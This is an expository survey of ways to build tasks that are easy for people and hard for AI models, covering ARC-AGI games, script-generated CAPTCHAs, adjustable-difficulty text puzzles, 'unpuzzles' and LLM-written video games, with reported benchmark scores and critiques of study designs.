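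Another reason came from the first two versions. The foundation had kept their official test puzzles secret, which prevents a model from memorising them. But the secret puzzles resembled the public ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that modern models can exploit the resemblance. A lab can ask a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning and repeat. After millions of puzzles, a secret puzzle is likely to resemble at least one of them.

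For the third version, the foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. It keeps 55 hidden games for the official competition and uses another 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks.

These are sensible reasons not to produce a test from one generator, but weaker reasons to have people design every game. A program that could invent new kinds of games, not just new instances of existing kinds, might also satisfy the novelty rule. The foundation has not published a comparison of handmade and generated games, so it is unclear how much designing the games by hand protected the test.

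### Generated puzzles as training data

Some successful systems trained on generated puzzles. The NVARC team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24%. They trained a small model on synthetic puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle's examples before it answered. Commercial models scored much higher a year later.

For those commercial models, the evidence is indirect. The foundation believes that leading labs trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether deliberately or not. It points to a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the usual ARC colour code does. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not that the material was generated, since the public handmade puzzles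 use the same code. Chollet wrote in his announcement about o3 that OpenAI had trained it on the public training set, which people had made.

Even less is known about the models that mastered the games. Kamradt said that the foundation always asks companies whether they have trained on ARC, and its rules are meant to discount gains from training on generated lookalikes. But its report on GPT-6 Astra does not include OpenAI's answer or describe what the model was trained on. Training on thousands of generated games might explain part of the improvement between July and September, as might better reasoning in general.

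*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly documented system that scored 75.6% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor. The system does not train on the test games. It tests ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and records what it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can consult later. This shows that a system can learn much about a new game while playing it. However, one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights that had undergone reinforcement learning, and the underlying model's original training may have included similar games.

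## CAPTCHAs generated by script

Unlike Hodel and Moffitt's ARC generators, the generators that websites need must be written to defeat strong models. Websites have used such generators for more than two decades. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass and current computer programs cannot. This definition includes both conditions for a human-easy task that AI fails, and also requires that a program produce the tasks and mark the answers.

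### What the definition requires

A test is "(α, β)-human executable" if at least a share α of the population passes it more than a share β of the time. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, for example, at least nine people in ten must each have a success rate above 80%. A high average success rate does not guarantee this. If half of all people always pass and the other half pass 60% of the time, the average is 80%, but only half the population has a success rate above 80%.

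Von Ahn and colleagues state that this property "can only be proven empirically". They add that results may differ between groups. Colour-blind people, for instance, may fail a test that requires telling colours apart. The definition sets no time limit, but they think a slow CAPTCHA would probably be useless in practice.

Nobody can prove that every program will fail a CAPTCHA. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is a program that passes the test, so some program can. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography, where people trust a code as long as nobody knows a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. A CAPTCHA should likewise depend on a problem that AI researchers currently agree is hard. If someone breaks the CAPTCHA, researchers gain a solution to that problem.

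The generator has to produce each instance together with its answer. Its code should also be public, so that only the random numbers behind a particular instance are secret. Humanity's First Exam and ARC-AGI-3 would not qualify, since both depend on keeping questions or games hidden. Animal-PIX, one of the 2003 examples, qualifies. The script picks a labelled picture of, say, a horse, distorts it, asks the visitor which of twenty animals it shows, and checks the reply against the label.

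Repetition can strengthen a weak test. A program that passes 10% of instances will pass two in a row only 1% of the time if the attempts are independent. People also fail more often when they have to pass twice, so repetition works best when the gap between people and programs is wide.

### The decline of earlier types

Yahoo! used one of the first CAPTCHAs, a distorted word that people had to read before opening an email account. By the time the 2003 paper appeared, two researchers had written a program that passed it about 80% of the time. Designers later switched to photographs and then small logic puzzles. In one of these, Bingo, the visitor swaps two cells of a three-by-three grid to complete a line.

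Until recently, AI agents failed most of the logic puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 to operate a web browser, solved at most 40.0%. By early 2026, reported scores were much higher. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved Select Animal puzzles every time and Bingo puzzles 80% to 90% of the time.

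*HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten other CAPTCHA families. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. Four of the eight models transcribed text without mistakes. Scores fell when the page around the puzzle contained distractions, and fell further when the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags supported its answer.

The decline has been uneven. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated new puzzles for the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld and gave the same 4,000 to two people and several models. The people solved 94.1%, while three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93.5% of the Bingo puzzles, but GPT-5.4 solved only 20%. In Dice Count, which requires adding up several dice, the best model solved 22.5% and the people solved 83%. The people had trouble with some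 types too, solving only 65.5% of the puzzles in one picture-selection type, barely more than GPT-5.4's 64%.

An image model generated many of the pictures in CaptchaArena, so two of the researchers inspected every generated image, and people labelled each dice picture with its correct total. Drawing the dice with a script avoids this work.

### How people chose the new families

Liu and colleagues looked for kinds of task that people do by intuition and agents do badly, rather than making the old puzzles harder. They sorted these tasks by five of agents' suspected weaknesses: reading the structure of a scene, combining evidence over time, counting exactly, remembering intermediate states, and turning a decision into the right mouse action. In Dice Roll Path, for example, the visitor imagines rolling a die along a drawn path and types the number that ends up on top. In Shadow Direction, the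 visitor uses the shadows in a picture to work out where the light is coming from.

For each candidate family that a script could generate, the researchers devised the rule, built the web page and wrote a generator that encodes the solution as it makes the puzzle. They then selected families in four steps:

1. They checked by hand that the generator worked and that the puzzles made sense to people.
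2. They produced a pilot set of 20 instances.
3. They ran Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from Google, on the pilot set and kept the family only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the instances.
4. They gave people ten randomly chosen pilot instances and kept the family only if people solved more than 90%.

Twenty-seven puzzle families passed the selection. Scripts generate 25 of them, and the main test set contains 20 puzzles from each of those. The other two, Mirror and Shadow Plausible, have 11 and 8 handmade puzzles, which brings the total to 519. The number of candidate families that failed is unknown, so the share that passed is also unknown.

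With only ten instances, the human threshold is less strict than it sounds. If people can solve only 80% of a family's puzzles, there is still about an 11% chance that ten single attempts all succeed (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

The script generates the puzzles, but people had to supply the ideas. It turned 25 ideas into 500 puzzles and could turn them into 500,000. There are fewer than 27 separate ideas, since six of the families hide something in moving noise.

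### One family in detail

Spooky Text is one of those six. The visitor watches a short animation of black and white specks and types the word that appears in it. Liu and colleagues drew on Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, who describe how a script can make such an animation:

1. The script takes a word and draws it as a mask M, where M(x, y) is 1 inside the letters and 0 everywhere else. The word is the answer key.
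2. It fills two sheets with random black and white specks. Sheet F is for the letters and sheet B is for the background.
3. For each frame, it slides the two sheets in opposite directions. It shows F wherever the mask is 1 and B wherever the mask is 0.

If the sheets move v rows per frame, the pixel at (x, y) in frame t is

F(x, y + vt) where M(x, y) = 1, and B(x, y − vt) where M(x, y) = 0.

Rows that leave the picture at one edge come back at the other.

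People see the word because human vision groups things that move together. When the animation stops, the word disappears. As long as both sheets have the same mixture of black and white, the letters in a single frame look just like the background.

Upadhyay and colleagues made 451 animations of words, objects and moving scenes with this method and a related one. People recognised about 98% of them, while every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. In the later project, people solved all ten Spooky Text puzzles they tried, and no model solved any.

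### What caused the models to fail

Across all 27 families, people solved 98.8% of the puzzles and took about 31 seconds on each one. The best of six models, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. The others solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on only five puzzles per family because of the cost and delay, so GPT-5.2's 5.9% is eight of 135 puzzles.

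The failures extended beyond Gemini 3 Flash, the model used to screen the families. It scored 3.2%, and four of the five models not used for screening scored lower.

A few of the successes were probably luck. If the die in Dice Roll Path has the usual six faces, a random guess is right 17% of the time. The two best models on that family got 15%.

Longer reasoning helped only a little. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four reasoning settings, and its score rose from 0.6% at the lowest to 3.2% at the highest, while its average reasoning grew from nothing to about 18,500 tokens (word fragments). They conclude that the main difficulty is perceiving the puzzle and acting on the page. This is plausible, because extra reasoning also helped little on the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam.

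Part of the difficulty comes from the harness. For the main results, Liu and colleagues used Browser-Use, open-source software that gave the model a screenshot at each step, a list of the page's interactive elements and a few other details. Ten of the 27 CAPTCHA families rely on animation. A screenshot of Spooky Text contains practically no trace of the word, so the model does not receive the motion that people use to read it. A score of zero on such a family is weak evidence about whether the model could solve it from video.

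GPT-5.2 scored zero on all ten animated families. It solved eight of the 85 puzzles (9%) in the other 17 families. People did far better on those 17 too, so the missing motion cannot explain most of the gap between people and the model.

Speed also matters. Red Dot requires the visitor to click dots as they appear, within a time limit, but GPT-5.2 sometimes took up to an hour on a single step. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each family, its average score doubled to 6.4%. Its score on Red Dot rose from 15% to 100%, which accounted for practically all of the net gain. Evidently the model could already see and click the dots, and had been failing because it lacked a method for the task.

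Other agents chose the wrong kind of mouse action. In one recorded attempt at a jigsaw, the agent pressed "Submit" at the sixth step without dragging a piece. Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of five ordinary jigsaws with the same harness, while the other five models solved none. The harness evidently allows dragging, so at least some of these failures must be due to the models.

Liu and colleagues also compared three harnesses, using Claude Opus 4.5 and the same 135 puzzles. The model solved none with CrewAI, two with Browser-Use and six with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own software. They concluded that a better harness helps but does not close the gap. The numbers are too small to show how much it helps. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 solved four puzzles with Browser-Use, so two runs with the same harness can differ by two puzzles.

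Evidence from the older puzzle types also suggests that the harness causes some failures. Zhang and colleagues note that in another test, MirrorCAPTCHA, every agent using Browser-Use scored zero on six of 18 types. They gave models direct control of the mouse and keyboard instead, but some still struggled with the procedure. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 56.6% on the four types that submit the answer automatically, but scored 0.5% or less on each of the 16 types that require pressing a submit button separately. Its overall score of 11.4% could therefore be mistaken for evidence that it can hardly see the puzzles.

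### How easy the puzzles are for people

The 98.8% figure comes from 268 attempts by people with a background in computer science. Liu and colleagues also tested eight people without that background, each on one puzzle from every family. Together they solved 85.2% of 216 puzzles. A participant aged between 80 and 90 had the lowest score, 66.7%. Two young participants with a primary-school education each scored 88.9%.

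By the 2003 definition, seven of these eight people had a success rate above 80%. Eight people are far too few to estimate the share for a whole population, but the difference between the groups suggests that 98.8% is too high for ordinary visitors. A family was kept only if people scored above 90% on it. The second group's average was lower than that, so some families would have failed the human check with these participants, but it is hard to tell which from only eight attempts per family.

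Some puzzles also took longer than average. The first group took about two minutes on 3D Viewpoint, in which the visitor picks out all the views of the same wire frame, and more than a minute on three other families. These times are still short enough for a human-easy task, but long for someone trying to log in to a website.

If the attempts were independent, requiring two puzzles in a row would cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 5.9% to about 0.3%. People like those in the first group would still pass 98% of the time, but people like those in the second would pass only 73%.

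### Results from later in 2026

The models in the original comparison came out around the end of 2025. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results, published in September, for 319 puzzles from 15 of the 27 families:

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 54.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% |

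Ant Group trained UI-Venus-2, its own model for operating apps and websites, partly on generated CAPTCHAs, which raises solve rates. Seed-2.0-Pro, a general-purpose model from ByteDance, scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.2 had, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the 15 chosen families may be easier than the other 12.

Claude's 2.8% looks too low to reflect its ability. The same model averaged 90.0% in the tests by Song and colleagues, while Ant Group measured only 23.3% on a selection of types from Open CaptchaWorld. Both the puzzles and the procedure differed. Song's agents could act, look at the result and act again, whereas Ant Group's instructions for CAPTCHAs require the complete sequence of actions at once. If Claude received the same instructions, it could not correct a misplaced click.

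The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, appear to have no published scores on these puzzles. The best score on the ARC games rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so the 5.9% score from early 2026 is a poor guide to what these models can do.

A website could not easily distinguish people from a program that solves 54.5% of puzzles by giving each visitor more puzzles. If people pass 85.2% of puzzles, as in the second human group, and attempts are independent, the site would have to give each visitor more than twenty puzzles to admit 95% of people and stop 95% of such programs. That would take over ten minutes at 31 seconds per puzzle.

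New puzzles from the same generators would not help much either, because a program that solves half of the existing puzzles will probably solve about half of the new ones. The site would need new puzzle families, and in all of these projects people still had to invent them.

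## Text puzzles with an adjustable difficulty setting

A script can generate text puzzles without drawing pictures or building web pages, as a CAPTCHA generator must. Its author can also easily add a difficulty setting. When models learn to solve the puzzles, the same script can make longer ones, so nobody has to invent a new kind of puzzle.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built several generators of this kind for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They wanted puzzles that would stay easy, though tedious, for people while every leading model failed at a high enough setting. The models of the time did fail at high settings, but it is less clear that the puzzles stayed easy for people.

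### Four generators and their settings

The counting generator picks a passage from a collection of Wikipedia text, and the task is to count how many times each of the passage's most common words appears. The settings are the length of the passage and the number of words to count. In another version, the task is to count how many times a single character appears.

The logic generator builds a formula out of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The solver picks which of four lists of truth values makes the formula true. In a second version, which also uses "for all" and "there exists", the solver picks the formula's exact opposite from four options. The main setting is depth, the maximum number of layers in the formula. Based on the probabilities that Malek and colleagues published, an average formula in the first version contains about 6 statements at depth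 4, 32 at depth 8 and 156 at depth 12. Another setting controls whether the statements are named with single letters, film words or random 20-character strings.

A third generator writes word problems about people who own, compare and give away fruit. The depth setting limits the number of deductions needed to get from the given facts to the answer. Other settings add more kinds of statement, such as two people swapping their apples, or facts about people irrelevant to the question.

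The travel generator creates a map of one-way connections between American cities, with fares. The solver has to plan a trip between two given cities that passes through at least a required number of other cities and stays within a budget. The settings include the number of cities on the map and the number to visit.

Malek and colleagues usually tried 20 random puzzles at each setting. These are some results for OpenAI's o1, one of the best models they tested:

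| Puzzle | Easy setting | Score | Hard setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 1 word, short text | 100% | 6 words, longer text | 95% |
| Logic, true case | depth 4 | 100% | depth 12 | 35% |
| Logic, opposite | depth 4, letters | 95% | depth 12, random strings | 62% |
| Word problems | depth 3 | 100% | depth 9 | 35% |
| Travel planning | 5 of 10 cities | 100% | 8 of 20 cities | 75% |

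A random guess on the logic puzzles is right 25% of the time, so 35% is close to guessing. The scores for the other puzzles are labeled pass@5, which usually means that a puzzle counts as solved if any of five attempts is right. If so, they overstate how often the models solve a puzzle in a single attempt.

A higher difficulty setting did not always lower the score. DeepSeek's R1 found the opposite of a formula only 15% of the time at depth 4, which is worse than guessing, but 82% of the time at depth 12 with the same letter names. A fault in the format or the marking seems more likely to explain the low score than a failure of logic.

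### One word problem from start to finish

The word-problem generator works backwards from the answer. One published example was made like this:

1. The script draws a person, a fruit and a number from 10 to 30. It gets Lindsay, apples and 13, so the answer key is 13.
2. It picks a rule that could lead to this fact, and invents the facts that the rule needs. Here they are that Nellie has 17 apples, that Arleth has 4 more than Mathew, and that Mathew's total differs from Arleth's by as much as Lindsay's differs from Nellie's.
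3. It then does the same for Nellie's 17 apples, and so on, until it reaches the depth limit or has no suitable rule left.
4. It turns the facts at the ends of the branches into 13 sentences, using templates, and asks how many apples Lindsay has.

The resulting diagram is a proof tree, with the answer at the root and the given facts at the leaves. The script never has to solve the problem, so its answer key is correct by construction, at least under the generator's own rules.

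The English is less precise. One sentence refers to "the number of apples that Mathew has more than Arleth", although Mathew has fewer. The generator computes this number as minus four, which puts Lindsay four below Nellie, at 13. A reader could just as reasonably treat the difference as positive and put her four above, at 21. In another puzzle, o1 identified both possible answers for a man called Gregorio and chose the one that gave him 35 onions, because the text also gave his age as 35.

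Adding irrelevant people creates another problem because the script then shuffles the sentences. "Dian has 13 apples" may come before or after the sentence where Dian receives seven more, and a reader could reasonably get a different total depending on the order.

### Word counting in 2025

On passages of up to 400 words, o1 was nearly perfect even with six words to count. Other models had already begun to fail, and with six words and the longer passages, GPT-4o scored 30%, R1 35% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 25%. o1 also fell below 40% when it had to count at least three words in texts of 2,000 words or more.

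Counting a single character was harder for most models, probably because they read text in chunks of several letters. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on the longer passages, while the newer o3 scored 45%.

Malek and colleagues found that, across the four kinds of puzzle, models failed because they overlooked facts in long texts, lost track of changing quantities or miscopied names. Sometimes they guessed instead of working through the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, called one logic formula "extremely complex" and chose an answer based on the formula's overall structure.

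### How small errors add up

Even a model that uses the right method will fail if a puzzle has enough steps. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

P = p × p × … × p = p^n.

With 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 99.9%, they succeed 90% of the time. Setting P to one half gives the length at which a solver succeeds half the time:

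n = ln(1/2) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The same chance applies to 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A designer can therefore make any model that occasionally slips fail by lengthening the puzzle, without finding anything the model doesn't understand.

The same formula applies to people. If a person gets 99.5% of steps right and a model gets 99%, the person solves a 100-step puzzle 61% of the time and the model 37%. At 300 steps, the figures are 22% and 5%, so the puzzle is no longer easy for either. If the model is more accurate per step, the person will start failing at shorter lengths than the model. A difficulty setting can therefore produce tasks that people find easy and models fail, but only if people make fewer mistakes per step, and only over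 a limited range of puzzle lengths.

### Whether the puzzles stay easy for people

Malek and colleagues argue that "the tasks do not become more difficult, just more tedious". They are right that a longer text requires no new idea, but no participants tried the puzzles, so the study does not show whether people can still get the right answer. Its four human annotators only graded models' answers to a separate set of riddles.

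At the word-counting setting where o1 fell below 40%, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about eight minutes just to read the 2,000 words. The three most common words in an English text make up roughly a tenth of it, so the reader has to tally about 200 occurrences. Someone who tallies each one with 99.5% accuracy will get all three totals right only about 37% of the time, unless two slips cancel out. People may be more careful than that, or may count twice, but the task is still not easy for them.

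It is even more doubtful that humans would find the logic puzzles easy. Many people without training would not know that "P implies Q" counts as true whenever P is false, and a formula at depth 12 has about 156 statements to work through.

The travel puzzle's difficulty depends on whether the solver spots a shortcut. The generator sets the budget by starting in a random city, always taking the cheapest connection to a city it has not yet visited, and adding up the fares. A solver who follows the same rule from the given starting city will find the stored route, barring ties. Otherwise, the solver has to search a list of about 475 fares for a puzzle with 20 cities and four means of transport.

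The paper also contains a small human error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added fares of $16, $32, $22 and $43 and got $93. Malek and colleagues correct this to $103, but the right total is $113. People also made mistakes on the much shorter questions in Humanity's First Exam.

At the lowest settings, the puzzles are surely easy for people, but most models of 2025 could already solve them. Character counting comes closest to being both easy for people and hard for models. Most models scored 30% or less on passages of 50 to 150 words, and a careful person could probably count one letter in such a passage within a few minutes.

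### Newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on these exact puzzles, but researchers have tested recent models on similar ones.

Dai and Fan (2026), *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting in its simplest form. Their script writes the same letter many times, separated by commas, and asks how many there are. They measured the longest list that each of 205 models could usually count exactly without tools. The median was 50 letters and the maximum was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96. Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but Opus 4.7 reached about 157 and Opus 5 at most 179. Switching on reasoning left the median unchanged, although it typically used over 200 times as many tokens.

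Claude Fable 5's failures look more like a limit on how far it can count than a steady rate of slips. Its accuracy stayed above 80% until 313 letters and dropped below 20% by 345. If its slips were independent, as the formula for accumulating errors assumes, and it succeeded half the time at 317 letters, its accuracy would fall to 80% at about 100 letters and to 20% only at about 740. Dai and Fan suggest that a model cannot keep its place in a row of identical letters by making notes, because nothing ties a note to a particular letter. They also assume that a person with a pencil could count without limit. They did not test this on anyone, but it is plausible for a few hundred letters, since a person can cross them off in tens.

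Ordinary text has more landmarks, so written reasoning helps more. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a test in which mostly small models counted target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% with three targets to 30% with ten and zero with twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy still fell as passages got longer.

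Recent models still take shortcuts. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a Qwen3.6 model had to judge how often "the" appeared in most messages in a long list of short ones. It checked the first 25 and assumed the rest were similar. Its answer was wrong because the test had put the less common kind of message first.

Models have improved unevenly on generated long-text tests. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) says leading models have largely saturated RULER, a standard test, but not OOLONG, which requires them to classify many items in a long document and combine the results.

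Economists use some tedious tasks to measure people's effort in experiments, on the assumption that a human is doing the work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models as images. Every model added three numbers correctly every time. When asked to count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones, the models averaged 27%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85%. A limit of 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, may have cut some attempts short. The study has no human scores, so it doesn't show how much better people would do.

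### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

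Accuracy on each puzzle fell to about zero beyond a certain size. The models also began to write less reasoning near that point, although their output limits allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

Critics found two faults in the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, no correct list of moves exists.

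The other fault was that some puzzles required answers longer than the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, a list for 13 disks would need about 82,000. Even 12 disks may have exceeded the limit, because the instructions required the complete list in both the reasoning and the answer.

Malek and colleagues say that *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) began as a joke but raised some legitimate concerns. The comment describes a simple alternative, which is to ask models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, so they evidently knew the method. The comment adds that a long solution is not necessarily a hard one, since each move takes almost no thought.

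In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, where solutions are far below the output limit, and that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Giving the models the solution method did not help. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers defend the ban on programs by saying they wanted to test reasoning, much as a teacher might ban a calculator.

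This reply addresses the output limit but does not establish a fundamental failure of reasoning. A steady rate of slips would also make accuracy collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 5 disks 73% of the time, 8 disks 8% of the time and 10 disks almost never. But a steady rate does not fit all the results. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve 5 disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved them almost every time. Larger puzzles seem to have made each move less reliable.

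The dispute matters less than it might seem for human-easy tasks, because Shojaee and colleagues give no human scores to show that people find their puzzles easy. At one move a second, a person would need 17 minutes to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, even without a mistake.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, making hard puzzles easier. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words by hand so that the answer became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles".

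In one of the original puzzles, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on. Ten lockers end up open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open, but a Gemini model still answered ten.

Every model did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals:

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
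|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Memorised solutions explain many of these failures. In 22 of its 97 answers, o1 was wrong and gave practically the same solution as for the original puzzle. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 40 times.

To test this explanation, Malek and colleagues had models rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. People checked the rewrites and edited some. All nine models tested did better on these context-shifted versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. If the models had been unable to do the reasoning, new wording should not have helped.

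The size of the improvement is less reliable, because the two sets were selected in opposite ways. Writers of the unpuzzles were instructed to try again if the change did not fool large models, whereas a context-shifted version was kept only if the model that rewrote it could also solve it. This alone would make the context-shifted set easier for models. Familiar wording also does not fully explain the failures, since o1 solved 77% of the difficult originals but a smaller share of the context-shifted versions.

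Nobody tested the unpuzzles on people, and at least one might mislead human readers too. In it, a man in the dark has blue, black and red socks and wants "one sock for each foot". The answer in the key is two, because any two socks will do. The model o1 answered four, which guarantees a matching pair, and many people would probably also assume that he wants matching socks.

People have to find and edit each unpuzzle, so the supply is small. A generator can vary a simple riddle without making it longer, so a failure cannot be due to length or tedium. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used this template: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. They changed only the numbers, which never exceeded seven. An early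 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, over 60 attempts at each. Newer reasoning models, such as R1 and o3-mini, did better, but their accuracy still varied widely on riddles of this type.

### Generators as training material

Nezhurina and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data from their riddles, and its results improved from zero to strong. Developers now use generators to produce training data on a much larger scale.

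*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 puzzle generators, each with a verifier that marks the answers. The subjects range from arithmetic and geometry to logic and common games. The library can test a model at different difficulty settings, and leading models struggled at the hard ones. It can also train a model by reinforcement learning. The generator makes a puzzle, the model attempts it several times, the verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write or mark the exercises, and the generators practically never run out of new ones, though a generator used for training may stop being a useful test sooner.

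A difficulty setting is arguably more useful in training than in a test. A model learns little from puzzles it always solves or always fails, so the trainer can raise the setting as the model improves. It does not matter whether people would find the puzzles easy. *TRON* (2026) applies the same method to picture puzzles, with 520 generators that adjust the difficulty during training.

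## Video games written by a language model

A puzzle generator reuses its author's idea with new numbers, and people may find the resulting puzzles tedious or too hard. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead drew its ideas from the charts of popular video games, which people have already shown they can learn and enjoy. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and four other universities, had a language model write simplified versions of 100 such games, then tested people and seven AI models on them.

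The argument for this source is that people designed these games for other people, so at least some players must be able to learn them. A game whose rules confused most players would rarely get thousands of good reviews.

The original games are hard to use as a test, however. Most are under copyright, and they run on many different engines and operating systems. AI companies may have trained on them, and commercial models respond too slowly to play real-time games that do not pause. Rebuilding the games avoids most of these problems, but reviewers praised the originals, and a rebuilt game may be worse.

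### From the store to the test

The researchers started with the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store, in 15 countries. That gives 7,500 entries but probably far fewer different games, since a hit appears in the charts of several countries. They also took 500 independent games from Steam, a store for computer games.

Games needed at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5 to be considered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave each game a suitability score out of 100. A suitable game takes only a few minutes to play, produces a numerical score and needs no special knowledge, such as the rules of poker. It can also be written in p5.js, a programming library for drawing in a web browser. After this screening, 100 games remained.

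Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for all the games from a description of each original game and a fixed specification. Every game must use only the keyboard, allow pauses and have several levels of increasing difficulty. The score must rise as the player progresses. Players must have enough lives to learn from their mistakes and be able to restart at any time.

Testing had two stages. First, a language model read the code, wrote a script that pressed keys and looked for bugs, and repaired the game until it passed. Then a person played the game and typed comments in ordinary language, which the model used to revise the code. This continued until the person judged that the game worked, resembled the original and was engaging enough. Each round took about two minutes, and the games needed 4.7 rounds on average. Ying and colleagues report that the whole process took about 30 minutes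 per game.

Water Sort, which they cite as an example of a game that requires planning, can illustrate the steps. The player sees several tubes containing layers of coloured water. A move pours the top layer of one tube onto the same colour in another, or into an empty tube, and the aim is to have a single colour in each. The controls and faults below are invented, but the steps are those of the pipeline:

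1. The game has good reviews, and Gemini gives it a high suitability score because a level is short and a program can easily count the finished tubes.
2. Claude writes the tubes, the pouring rule and the levels. Phone players tap the tubes, so the new version needs keys instead, perhaps arrows to choose a tube and the space bar to pour.
3. The test script tries various pours and finds that one of them freezes the game. Claude fixes the bug.
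4. A person plays and notices that the first level takes only one pour, while the third has no solution. They type this in, and Claude rewrites the levels.
5. Three of the researchers rate the finished game from 0 to 5 on each of seven abilities. Their scale puts a Water Sort puzzle at 3 for planning, because the player has to think several pours ahead.

### Why a person still plays each game

Ying and colleagues found that language models can write playable casual games but often struggle to design interesting levels. Many of the levels were "too trivial or impossible". A script that presses keys may not detect an impossible level, since a Water Sort level with no solution can still run without errors. A program that searches all possible pours could detect it, but each new game would need its own solver. A solver for a timing game would also need to account for human reflexes.

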